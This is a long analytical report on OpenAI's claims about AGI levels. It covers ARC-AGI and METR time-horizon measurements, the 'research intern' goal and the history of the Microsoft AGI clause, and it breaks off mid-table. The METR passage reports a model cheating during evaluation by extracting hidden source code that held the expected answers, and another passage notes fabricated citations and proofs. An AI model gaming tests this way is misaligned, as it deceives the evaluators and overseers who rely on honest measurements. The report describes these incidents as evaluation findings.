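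o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's budget of $10,000, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The organization, which runs the contest, called it a "genuine breakthrough" and a significant leap in AI's ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI had trained the tested version on public ARC puzzles, which makes the comparison with untrained people less even.

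o3 was also expensive to run. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a bill of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. The expensive setting used roughly 172 times as much computing power, at a price OpenAI did not disclose. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported a later estimate of around $200 a puzzle for the cheaper setting, and at that rate the expensive setting would cost about $34,000 a puzzle. OpenAI's criterion for a Reasoner sets no limit on cost, so o3 could count as one even if hiring a person with a doctorate were much cheaper.

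Some observers immediately asked whether o3 was AGI. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, said it was not. Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* that Chollet called o3 a big milestone but said it still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks. ARC-AGI could not have settled the question, because it is a research tool and "not an acid test for AGI", according to a description quoted in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*.

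Two later results supported Chollet's caution. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the released version, at a medium setting, scored about twice the 30% at which similar systems had levelled off. This was a strong result, but well short of the December version's 87.5%. ARC Prize also estimated that o3 at a low setting would solve 4% of a second set of puzzles, which people with no training could solve within two attempts.

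In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Employees posted hints about coming models, and rumours spread that the company had already built AGI in secret, which it had never claimed. On January 20 Altman denied it: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025).

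The denial did not contradict the level 2 claim, since Altman had said at DevDay that most people would probably not call even a level 3 system AGI. It also carried more weight than that claim, because Altman, as OpenAI's chief executive, usually gains from high expectations, and here he was lowering them. He still had a motive to lower them, since a public that expected AGI in February would have found any real product disappointing.

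### "PhD-level" as a label

Other people repeated the doctorate comparison without its conditions. In the description of *How To Build The Future*, Y Combinator advertised its interview with Altman by referring to language models that "can reason at PhD levels". *Towards Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of research on reasoning models, went further and reported that o3 "is considered to have literal doctorate-level intelligence". When the survey appeared in January 2025, OpenAI had opened o3 only to safety researchers who applied for access. The original comparison concerned a different model, on one test in three sciences.

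OpenAI itself broadened the comparison when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Altman likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject the user needed. This claim to expertise in any subject is much stronger than OpenAI's claim in September 2024, when it warned that the GPQA result did not mean its model was superior to people with doctorates in all respects. It also goes beyond the criterion for a Reasoner, which covers only basic problems.

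Altman told reporters that GPT-5 was generally intelligent, but he did not call it AGI. He said it still lacked something important because it did not keep learning from new information after its release.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind dismissed talk of "PhD intelligences" as nonsense the following month at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. He said the models had some doctoral-level abilities, but a general intelligence would have to perform at that level across the board. Chatbots still made mistakes in school mathematics and simple counting if a user phrased the question in a certain way. He also said the models lacked continual learning, so he and Altman agreed on much of what was missing but disagreed on whether "PhD-level" was a fair description of the models' abilities.

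The SimpleBench scores supported Hassabis, although he runs a competitor and had an interest in disputing OpenAI's marketing. GPT-5 scored 56.7% and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro scored 61.6%, well above o1 but more than 20 points below the nine people. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.4%, barely higher than GPT-5 Pro.

That gap has since almost closed. Anthropic's Claude Fable, which later led SimpleBench, scored 81.9%, less than two points from the average of nine people. That difference is too small to show whether the model or people reason better about everyday situations.

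## OpenAI's claims to have reached agents and a research intern

In 2025 OpenAI launched three products that it called agents. Operator, released on January 23, used a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. Deep research, released on February 2, searched the web and wrote reports with citations. ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, combined the abilities of the other two. Level 3 on OpenAI's scale is also called "Agents", but the fuller description of that level requires systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user, which none of the three products came close to doing at launch.

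Models could later complete software tasks that take a person several days, although they still failed often. By then OpenAI was also aiming to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, it said it had met that goal, and in November it published new success rates for its research agents.

### The word "agent" and level 3

As a type of product, an agent is software that can take actions, such as clicking, typing, searching or running programs, as well as answer questions. A company can fairly call its software an agent even if the software fails at most of its tasks. But whether the company has reached level 3 depends on how much work the software can do.

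Operator was an agent in the product sense, but users could not have left it to work alone for days. OpenAI reported that the model behind it completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people completed about 72%. Operator also handed control back to the user for logins and payments.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman made the broader claim that 2025 had brought agents able to do real cognitive work and that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find novel insights. The essay does not mention OpenAI's levels, but these two stages match levels 3 and 4. Altman was right about 2025 under the short definition of level 3, which an agent could meet by placing a single grocery order.

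OpenAI alone decided whether its products counted as agents, and it had a commercial reason to say they did, since Operator was at first available only to subscribers paying $200 a month. As with level 2, no known contract penalized OpenAI for claiming level 3 too early.

The fuller description is stricter, but "several days" could mean either how long the software runs or how long a person would need for the same work. Deep research usually took 5 to 30 minutes to do work that OpenAI said would take a person many hours. A much better version might do three days of human work in a few hours, and it would be more useful than a slow agent that ran for days. A broken agent could run for a week and accomplish nothing. The amount of human work is therefore the more sensible standard, and it is the one outsiders have measured.

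### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a type of average that a single very slow person affects less. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then gives the model tools and lets it try each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, which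 can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours and k equal to 1 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore fail at shorter tasks and complete longer ones.

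Real results are less smooth than the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon does not directly measure how long a model can keep running. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the comparison also lack an employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, but someone familiar with the project might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because a computer has to be able to score the results.

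METR's main figures come from software work, which was not Operator's purpose. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other areas, using less robust data. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models read the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model with a software horizon of 110 minutes would have a computer-use horizon of one to three minutes.

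### When models reached several days of work

The table shows how horizons grew after OpenAI launched Operator. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. METR changed its tasks over this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Release | Time horizon on software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
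| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

Deep research, one of OpenAI's first agents, ran on a version of o3, which succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a programmer a little under two hours. Three eight-hour days of work is 13 times as long. GPT-5, released three weeks after ChatGPT agent, reached the same success rate only on tasks less than a tenth as long as those three days.

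Faisal reports that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would take about a year to grow from GPT-5's horizon to 24 working hours, reaching that length around August 2026. This fits the result for Astra. On software tasks, then, models met the fuller description of level 3 about a year and a half after OpenAI began selling agents, if "several days" means days of human work and succeeding half the time is enough. Users would probably expect a higher success rate from an assistant they left alone for three days.

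The exact date is uncertain because METR could not reliably measure the most capable models. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results on May 8, 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It had too few long tasks to distinguish a model that can do two days of work from one that can do five.

Cheating also made the results harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, because a run can look successful when the model hasn't done the work. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's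 summary before publication.

In November 2026 METR updated its time-horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described the models as getting harder to measure as they improved. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

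METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The bar was presumably lower than the level at which a model would be useful to METR's staff. Work that takes several days usually involves some decisions that no automatic test can score, so the work-week figure probably overstates what a user could hand over to an agent.

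If "several days" instead means running time, METR's figures cannot settle the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task on a newer version of OSWorld, where speed is an advantage. This reading would place faster agents further from level 3, which is a good reason to reject it.

### Level 4 and new discoveries

OpenAI's public statements about level 4, Innovators, have mostly been forecasts and reports of results. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but it did not say which of these would make a model an Innovator.

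The short definition, AI that can aid in invention, was easy to meet because an aid doesn't have to work alone or be right every time. GPT-5 met it in case studies published by OpenAI, in which it helped researchers obtain new scientific results. OpenAI picked the examples to show where the model was useful, and said that expert oversight was still essential because GPT-5 could make up citations and plausible proofs.

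The fuller description requires AI that can come up with innovations. The best evidence for this came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Even without those three, the release contained many new results that the model had found, so OpenAI had a good case for level 4 in mathematics.

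The case was weaker in OpenAI's own field. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI researchers credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's description of level 4 does not specify a field or a number of innovations, so one could say the level was reached with GPT-5's case studies, with the October proofs, or only with some later model that invents across many fields.

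The proofs also add to the doubts about the order of the levels, since a model can find one without being a dependable Agent.

### The research intern

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Accounts of what the intern had to do changed over the following year. The earliest description below comes from a news article, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), and the next from Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). The last comes from *Research acceleration* (2026), in which OpenAI announced that it had met the goal.

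| Date | What the intern should be able to do |
|---|---|
| October 2025, as reported in March 2026 | run experiments autonomously, analyze data and make small scientific discoveries |
| March 2026 | work autonomously on tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

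The goal included tasks lasting a few days in both March and September, but in September OpenAI described the work as "under human direction" rather than "autonomous" and added that the tasks should be well defined. These changes make the goal easier to meet, though they still fit the word "intern", since real interns work under direction on tasks defined by others. Dropping the small discoveries would matter more, but it is less certain that they were ever part of the goal. The article may have combined the livestream with OpenAI's separate forecast about discoveries, published a few days later.

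When OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, most of its evidence concerned how much its researchers used agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that they also had far more computing power. One team had stopped holding its help sessions for colleagues with technical problems after attendance fell.

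These figures show that researchers found the agents worth using, but they don't show that an agent could do a task lasting several days. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, the 3.1 workdays measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. METR similarly counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. Likewise, running four agents for six hours each on separate jobs doesn't show that any of them can do a three-day job.

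OpenAI also found that agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July, but that agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with an intern who works under direction, but not with the autonomous intern described in March.

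Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. OpenAI had a reason to judge itself leniently, because missing the deadline would have been embarrassing. It was not simply boasting, however, since its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned on the same weekend that faster AI progress was creating new dangers and called on companies to slow down (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

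The new goal also moved attention from AGI to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Willison (2026) suspected in *Research acceleration* that this was OpenAI's "new AGI". The claim to have reached a research intern is easier to test than one about general intelligence, because an intern has a job to do.

### The November success rates

OpenAI published more detailed results on November 18 in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". The rates below, taken from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention.

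| Type of task | Period in 2026 | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

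These numbers come from real work rather than a test. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examined agents' work sessions and judged whether they had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks with clear evidence of the true outcome, and left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would have taken, whereas METR times real people on most of its tasks. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the new rates are not a direct continuation of the September series.

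Several choices could therefore inflate the success rate. If agents' failures are harder to confirm than their successes, leaving out uncertain cases raises the rate. If the classifier overestimates how long a task would take a person, it can count an easy one-hour job as a two-to-four-hour task. An AI judge may also accept work that looks finished but contains a mistake. OpenAI could check for these errors by having people outside the company grade a random sample of sessions.

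OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Such a change could raise the success rate even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents always complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If a quarter of the tasks are routine, the overall rate is about 23%. If researchers learn to hand over mostly routine work, so that it makes up 72% of the total, the rate rises to 46%, which would match the whole increase from March to October.

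A change that large is unlikely to be the full explanation. In September OpenAI found that researchers were handing over longer and more complex tasks, which would have lowered the rate. However, the difference between 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code shows that the type of work can matter more than its length. Spotting a problem in a training run requires different skills from writing code that must work with the rest of a large system.

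The reported rates cover tasks of up to eight hours, but the intern's tasks could take a few days. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October rates gives a time horizon of a little over two hours and suggests that an intern working unaided would complete a three-day task about 17% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two points, and OpenAI's criterion allows human direction, which would raise the rate.

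Two hours is also far below the work week that Astra reached on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this comparison at 80% reliability. He estimates from other benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 would have a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

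The ratio probably exaggerates the difference in ability. His METR figure is an extrapolation to a level of difficulty where METR had called measurements unreliable, and it describes the best models, which OpenAI's researchers may not have been using for every task. When he matches the models, the ratio falls from 133 to 33. Some requests in real research are also impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, while METR makes sure its tasks can be done. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks.

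The researchers also had mixed opinions of the agents. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. Agents that are poor at choosing experiments can still be very valuable if they run them quickly.

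### What a deadline and success rates add

The intern claim was easier to assess than "we clearly got to level two". Altman had named the month in advance, so OpenAI could not wait for a convenient time to make the claim, and silence in September 2026 would have looked like failure. The published rates also include results unfavorable to OpenAI, such as the 25% for serving code and the frequent interventions, and a reader can use them to reach a less flattering conclusion than OpenAI did.

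However, OpenAI never said in advance what share of three-day tasks the intern had to complete to meet the goal, how much help it could have or who would pick the tasks. "Can carry out" might mean nine times in ten or only occasionally. If OpenAI had set a target, such as completing half of a fixed set of three-day tasks with no more than one intervention each, outsiders could have told whether it met the goal.

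Other companies' figures are of little use for judging OpenAI's claims. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures the share of all work that an AI does, whereas OpenAI's rates measure success on the tasks its researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic let METR examine internal data on how quickly its models were improving, but redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

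OpenAI's next deadline is March 2028, for an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, again under human supervision. Choosing what to study would be a much larger part of this researcher's job than of an intern's. In OpenAI's records for August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced.

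## The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI risked little by calling its models Reasoners or its products agents, but for almost seven years, declaring that it had built AGI would have changed its contract with Microsoft. The terms that tied Microsoft's rights and OpenAI's payments to AGI became known as the AGI clause. The companies rewrote these terms several times and published only parts of them.

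| Version | Who would judge | Test | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft would have no licence to the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | the board, according to OpenAI's website | systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI could limit Microsoft's access to later technology |
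| October 28, 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel would verify it | not published | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| February 27, 2026 | as in October | as in October | as in October |
| April 27, 2026 | nobody | none | nothing |

### The original terms

In July 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power. It considered building a product to pay for it, but feared that this would change the company's focus. It announced that it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The deal made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling those technologies and did not include AGI itself.

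The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a copy of an item from The Verge. OpenAI's charter has the same definition, but with "systems" in the plural. Read literally, the contract requires a single system to meet this standard, whereas a collection of specialized systems might satisfy the charter.

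According to OpenAI's website, as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit "determines when we've attained AGI", and such a system is excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models but had no claim on the AGI system, which OpenAI could have withheld or offered to Microsoft's competitors.

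The board was a better judge than OpenAI's sales staff would have been, since its duty was to the nonprofit's mission. But the organization it governed stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, and the contract's definition of AGI gave the board a lot of freedom because it didn't specify which jobs or workers to compare the system with.

### The $100 billion test

A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced some of this judgement with a profit threshold. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion.

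The profit test makes sense as protection for an investor, because it let Microsoft keep its access until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay early investors their capped returns in full. But it is a poor test of general intelligence. A narrow system might pass by discovering several very profitable drugs, while one that outperformed people at every job might fail if competition kept its price close to its running cost.

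The test also required only that OpenAI's systems have "the ability to generate" the money, not that OpenAI had already earned it. A judge would have needed a profit forecast, which depends on prices, rivals and costs as well as on what the systems can do. Two honest forecasters could easily have disagreed by tens of billions of dollars.

The threshold may also have risen over time. California Insider reported on a January 2023 Microsoft memo, discussed at the Musk trial, which set a target return of $92 billion on Microsoft's $13 billion investment. The target would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20% a year until OpenAI met it. Even without inflation, four such increases would more than double the target, to about $191 billion. If the AGI threshold followed the investors' maximum return, as the reported wording implies, it would have grown at the same rate. Microsoft's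 chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered questions about the $92 billion by pointing out that the return could also have been zero or negative.

OpenAI's website, as quoted by Fortune in July 2024, still left the decision about AGI to the board and did not mention profits. The profit figure may have been only one of several definitions in force, since an Ars Technica article excerpted in Slashdot's *What is AGI?* calls it "one definition" that the companies had reportedly agreed on. Either way, an outsider who checked a future declaration against the charter might have used a different criterion from the one that determined the financial consequences.

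### A threat that worked best unused

By 2025 the companies were in bitter negotiations, partly because they could not agree on what AGI meant. The same Ars Technica article, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI.

This belief gave OpenAI bargaining power even if it was wrong. Suppose Microsoft valued its access to future models at $50 billion and saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would declare AGI and have the declaration upheld. Removing the clause would then have been worth $5 billion to Microsoft, even if it thought the models fell far short of AGI. A declaration that eventually failed in court could also have hurt Microsoft, because its customers would have spent years unsure whether it could keep selling OpenAI's technology.

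Carrying out the threat to declare AGI would have been dangerous for OpenAI, which ran its business largely on Microsoft's data centres. A poorly supported declaration could have led to a lawsuit with its most important supplier, leaving a court to decide what AGI meant. Casual remarks carried some of the same risk. If an executive told an audience that a model was AGI, Microsoft could ask whether OpenAI was preparing to end its access, and anyone who wanted the licence to end could quote the remark as an admission. Microsoft also had reason to be careful, since lavish praise of a model it sold might support the argument that its licence didn't cover that model.

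On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, Nadella called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He had an interest in saying so, because Microsoft had more to lose from a declaration than anyone else. But the objection is sound because, as with the research intern, a company that judges itself can nearly always find some measure on which it succeeds.

The clause gave OpenAI no straightforward reason to be honest about AGI. A penalty for false claims makes a claim more believable, but a successful declaration would have benefited OpenAI even if it were false. OpenAI was cautious because a declaration would probably have led to a dispute with Microsoft. Denials also served its interests, since they kept the licence intact and the partnership calm. This is another reason to read Altman's January 2025 statement that OpenAI had not built AGI as more than a correction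 of rumours, although there was also plenty of evidence that the statement was true.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk, who was outside the partnership, made the first attempt to use the clause in court. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $38 million in its early years, and he sued the company in San Francisco on February 29, 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024) reported that he asked the court to determine whether GPT-4 might qualify as AGI. If it did, Microsoft's licence would not cover a model Microsoft was already selling.

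Musk dropped that suit and filed another in federal court in August. In the new complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he asked the court to declare the whole licence void because, he argued, it violated OpenAI's nonprofit mission. If the court found the licence valid, he asked for a ruling that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation language models were AGI and therefore not covered by the licence. According to the complaint, the defendants, including OpenAI, denied that any of these models was AGI.

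In a reversal of the usual roles, a critic with a competing company, xAI, was claiming a very high level for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was arguing for a lower one. OpenAI's position was consistent with what it had told its staff a month earlier, that it was at level 1 of its five levels.

OpenAI also had the stronger argument. GPT-4 was broad, but it mostly acted only when a person gave it an instruction, so it was hardly "highly autonomous". It also did not outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's researchers had rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and placed OpenAI's definition three levels higher. Musk might have had a point under a looser definition, such as that of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who treated breadth as the main criterion, but the contract did not use one. Its reported profit test would not obviously have helped him, since he would have had to show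 that the models could earn about $100 billion.

Musk faced a further difficulty because OpenAI's website said the board would decide when the company had reached AGI. A court might well have considered only whether the board had acted in good faith, without deciding what GPT-4 could do.

The question soon dropped out of the list of claims. *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024) lists 26 counts on behalf of Musk and his fellow plaintiffs, from breach of contract to racketeering, but none was a request to declare GPT-4 AGI. In May 2025, the judge's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) allowed several claims to continue, including fraud and breach of an implied contract, but did not rule on whether any model was AGI.

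The case went to trial in spring 2026 over whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. AGI was a constant background topic because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", as The Information reported, and stopped both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the trial ended without a finding on Musk's allegation that GPT-4 was AGI.

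### The expert panel

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI no longer has the final decision on whether it has reached AGI. An independent expert panel must verify any declaration it makes (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement accompanied OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. After the conversion, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion.

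If OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would now have lost less than before. It would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. But those rights would no longer have been exclusive, and Microsoft would no longer have been the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, the service through which developers build on its models. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030, but kept the model weights and the code needed to run the models.

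OpenAI's clearest gain would have been financial, because it had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would have lost less than the full amount of those payments, because its 27% stake in OpenAI would have gained roughly 27 cents in value for every dollar OpenAI no longer paid, ignoring tax.

The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so "prior to AGI being declared", its models had to stay within limits on computing power. On that wording, a declaration would have lifted the limits even before the panel had ruled. OpenAI would have had to consider that declaring AGI might remove restrictions on a competitor as well as on itself.

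The panel was an improvement on a decision by OpenAI alone because it gave outsiders a say. The two companies also had opposing interests in the result, so each would have had a reason to object to experts who favoured the other.

How well the panel would have worked depends on details the companies did not disclose. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that they had not named the panel's members or its criteria, and that Altman and Nadella showed no shared definition or timeline in a joint podcast. The missing criteria matter most because they determine what the panel would have needed. It would have needed people who can assess a business forecast to apply the $100 billion test, and evidence about how AI compares with workers across the economy to apply the charter's definition. Gathering that evidence is a far larger task than scoring a benchmark.

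In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term," as The Decoder noted. Two months later, OpenAI signed an agreement in which a large stream of payments depended on that term. Altman may have been right about ordinary conversation, but a contract that uses a vague term needs a more precise definition, and the public could not see one.

### Unchanged in February, gone in April

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. A joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) the same day said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. This information was useful to new investors because a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. But the statement did not repeat the definition, which most readers had never seen.

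The assurance held for exactly two months, until the companies published new terms on April 27. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 but lost exclusivity immediately, without AGI having been reached. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models, which had been 20% of sales through its cloud service Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

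The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison, The Verge and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, all inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect. Brockman confirmed this in September when he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

A dispute about cloud services, rather than progress in AI, seems to have prompted the change. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft feared this would breach the existing contract. Altman and Nadella negotiated the new terms personally.

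The April terms gave both sides a fixed arrangement in place of an uncertain one. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have saved about three years of payments, compared with the April terms, if a panel had verified AGI in 2027. If the panel had not verified AGI until 2040, OpenAI would have paid for a decade longer than under the April terms. Microsoft faced the same uncertainty about how long it would receive payments. A long dispute over the meaning of AGI would also have put its cloud business with OpenAI at risk. Foley notes that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

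### No agreed way to check a declaration

The panel was part of the contract for six months. OpenAI is not known to have made the formal declaration that would have started its work, and no findings or members' names are publicly known.

The clause contained the only agreed procedure for checking whether a developer had reached AGI, and nothing has replaced it since the clause ended. The procedure had serious gaps, but it required OpenAI to convince someone else before a declaration took full effect. An earlier version of OpenAI's page *Our structure* left the decision to the board, but the current version does not assign it to anyone.

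Microsoft's incentives changed as well. It had years of access to OpenAI's models and research methods, so it could judge an AGI claim better than almost anyone else outside the company, and the clause gave it a strong financial reason to dispute a premature one. It no longer has that reason, and as a major shareholder it may even profit from an AGI announcement if investors believe it and OpenAI's value rises.

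## Altman, Huang and Brockman on AGI in early 2026

Between February and April 2026, Altman, Huang and Brockman spoke publicly about how close AGI was, each using a different meaning of the term. At the time, reaching AGI still had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

| Speaker | Statement | What AGI meant | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (February) | "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | unclear | he meant it spiritually, not literally |
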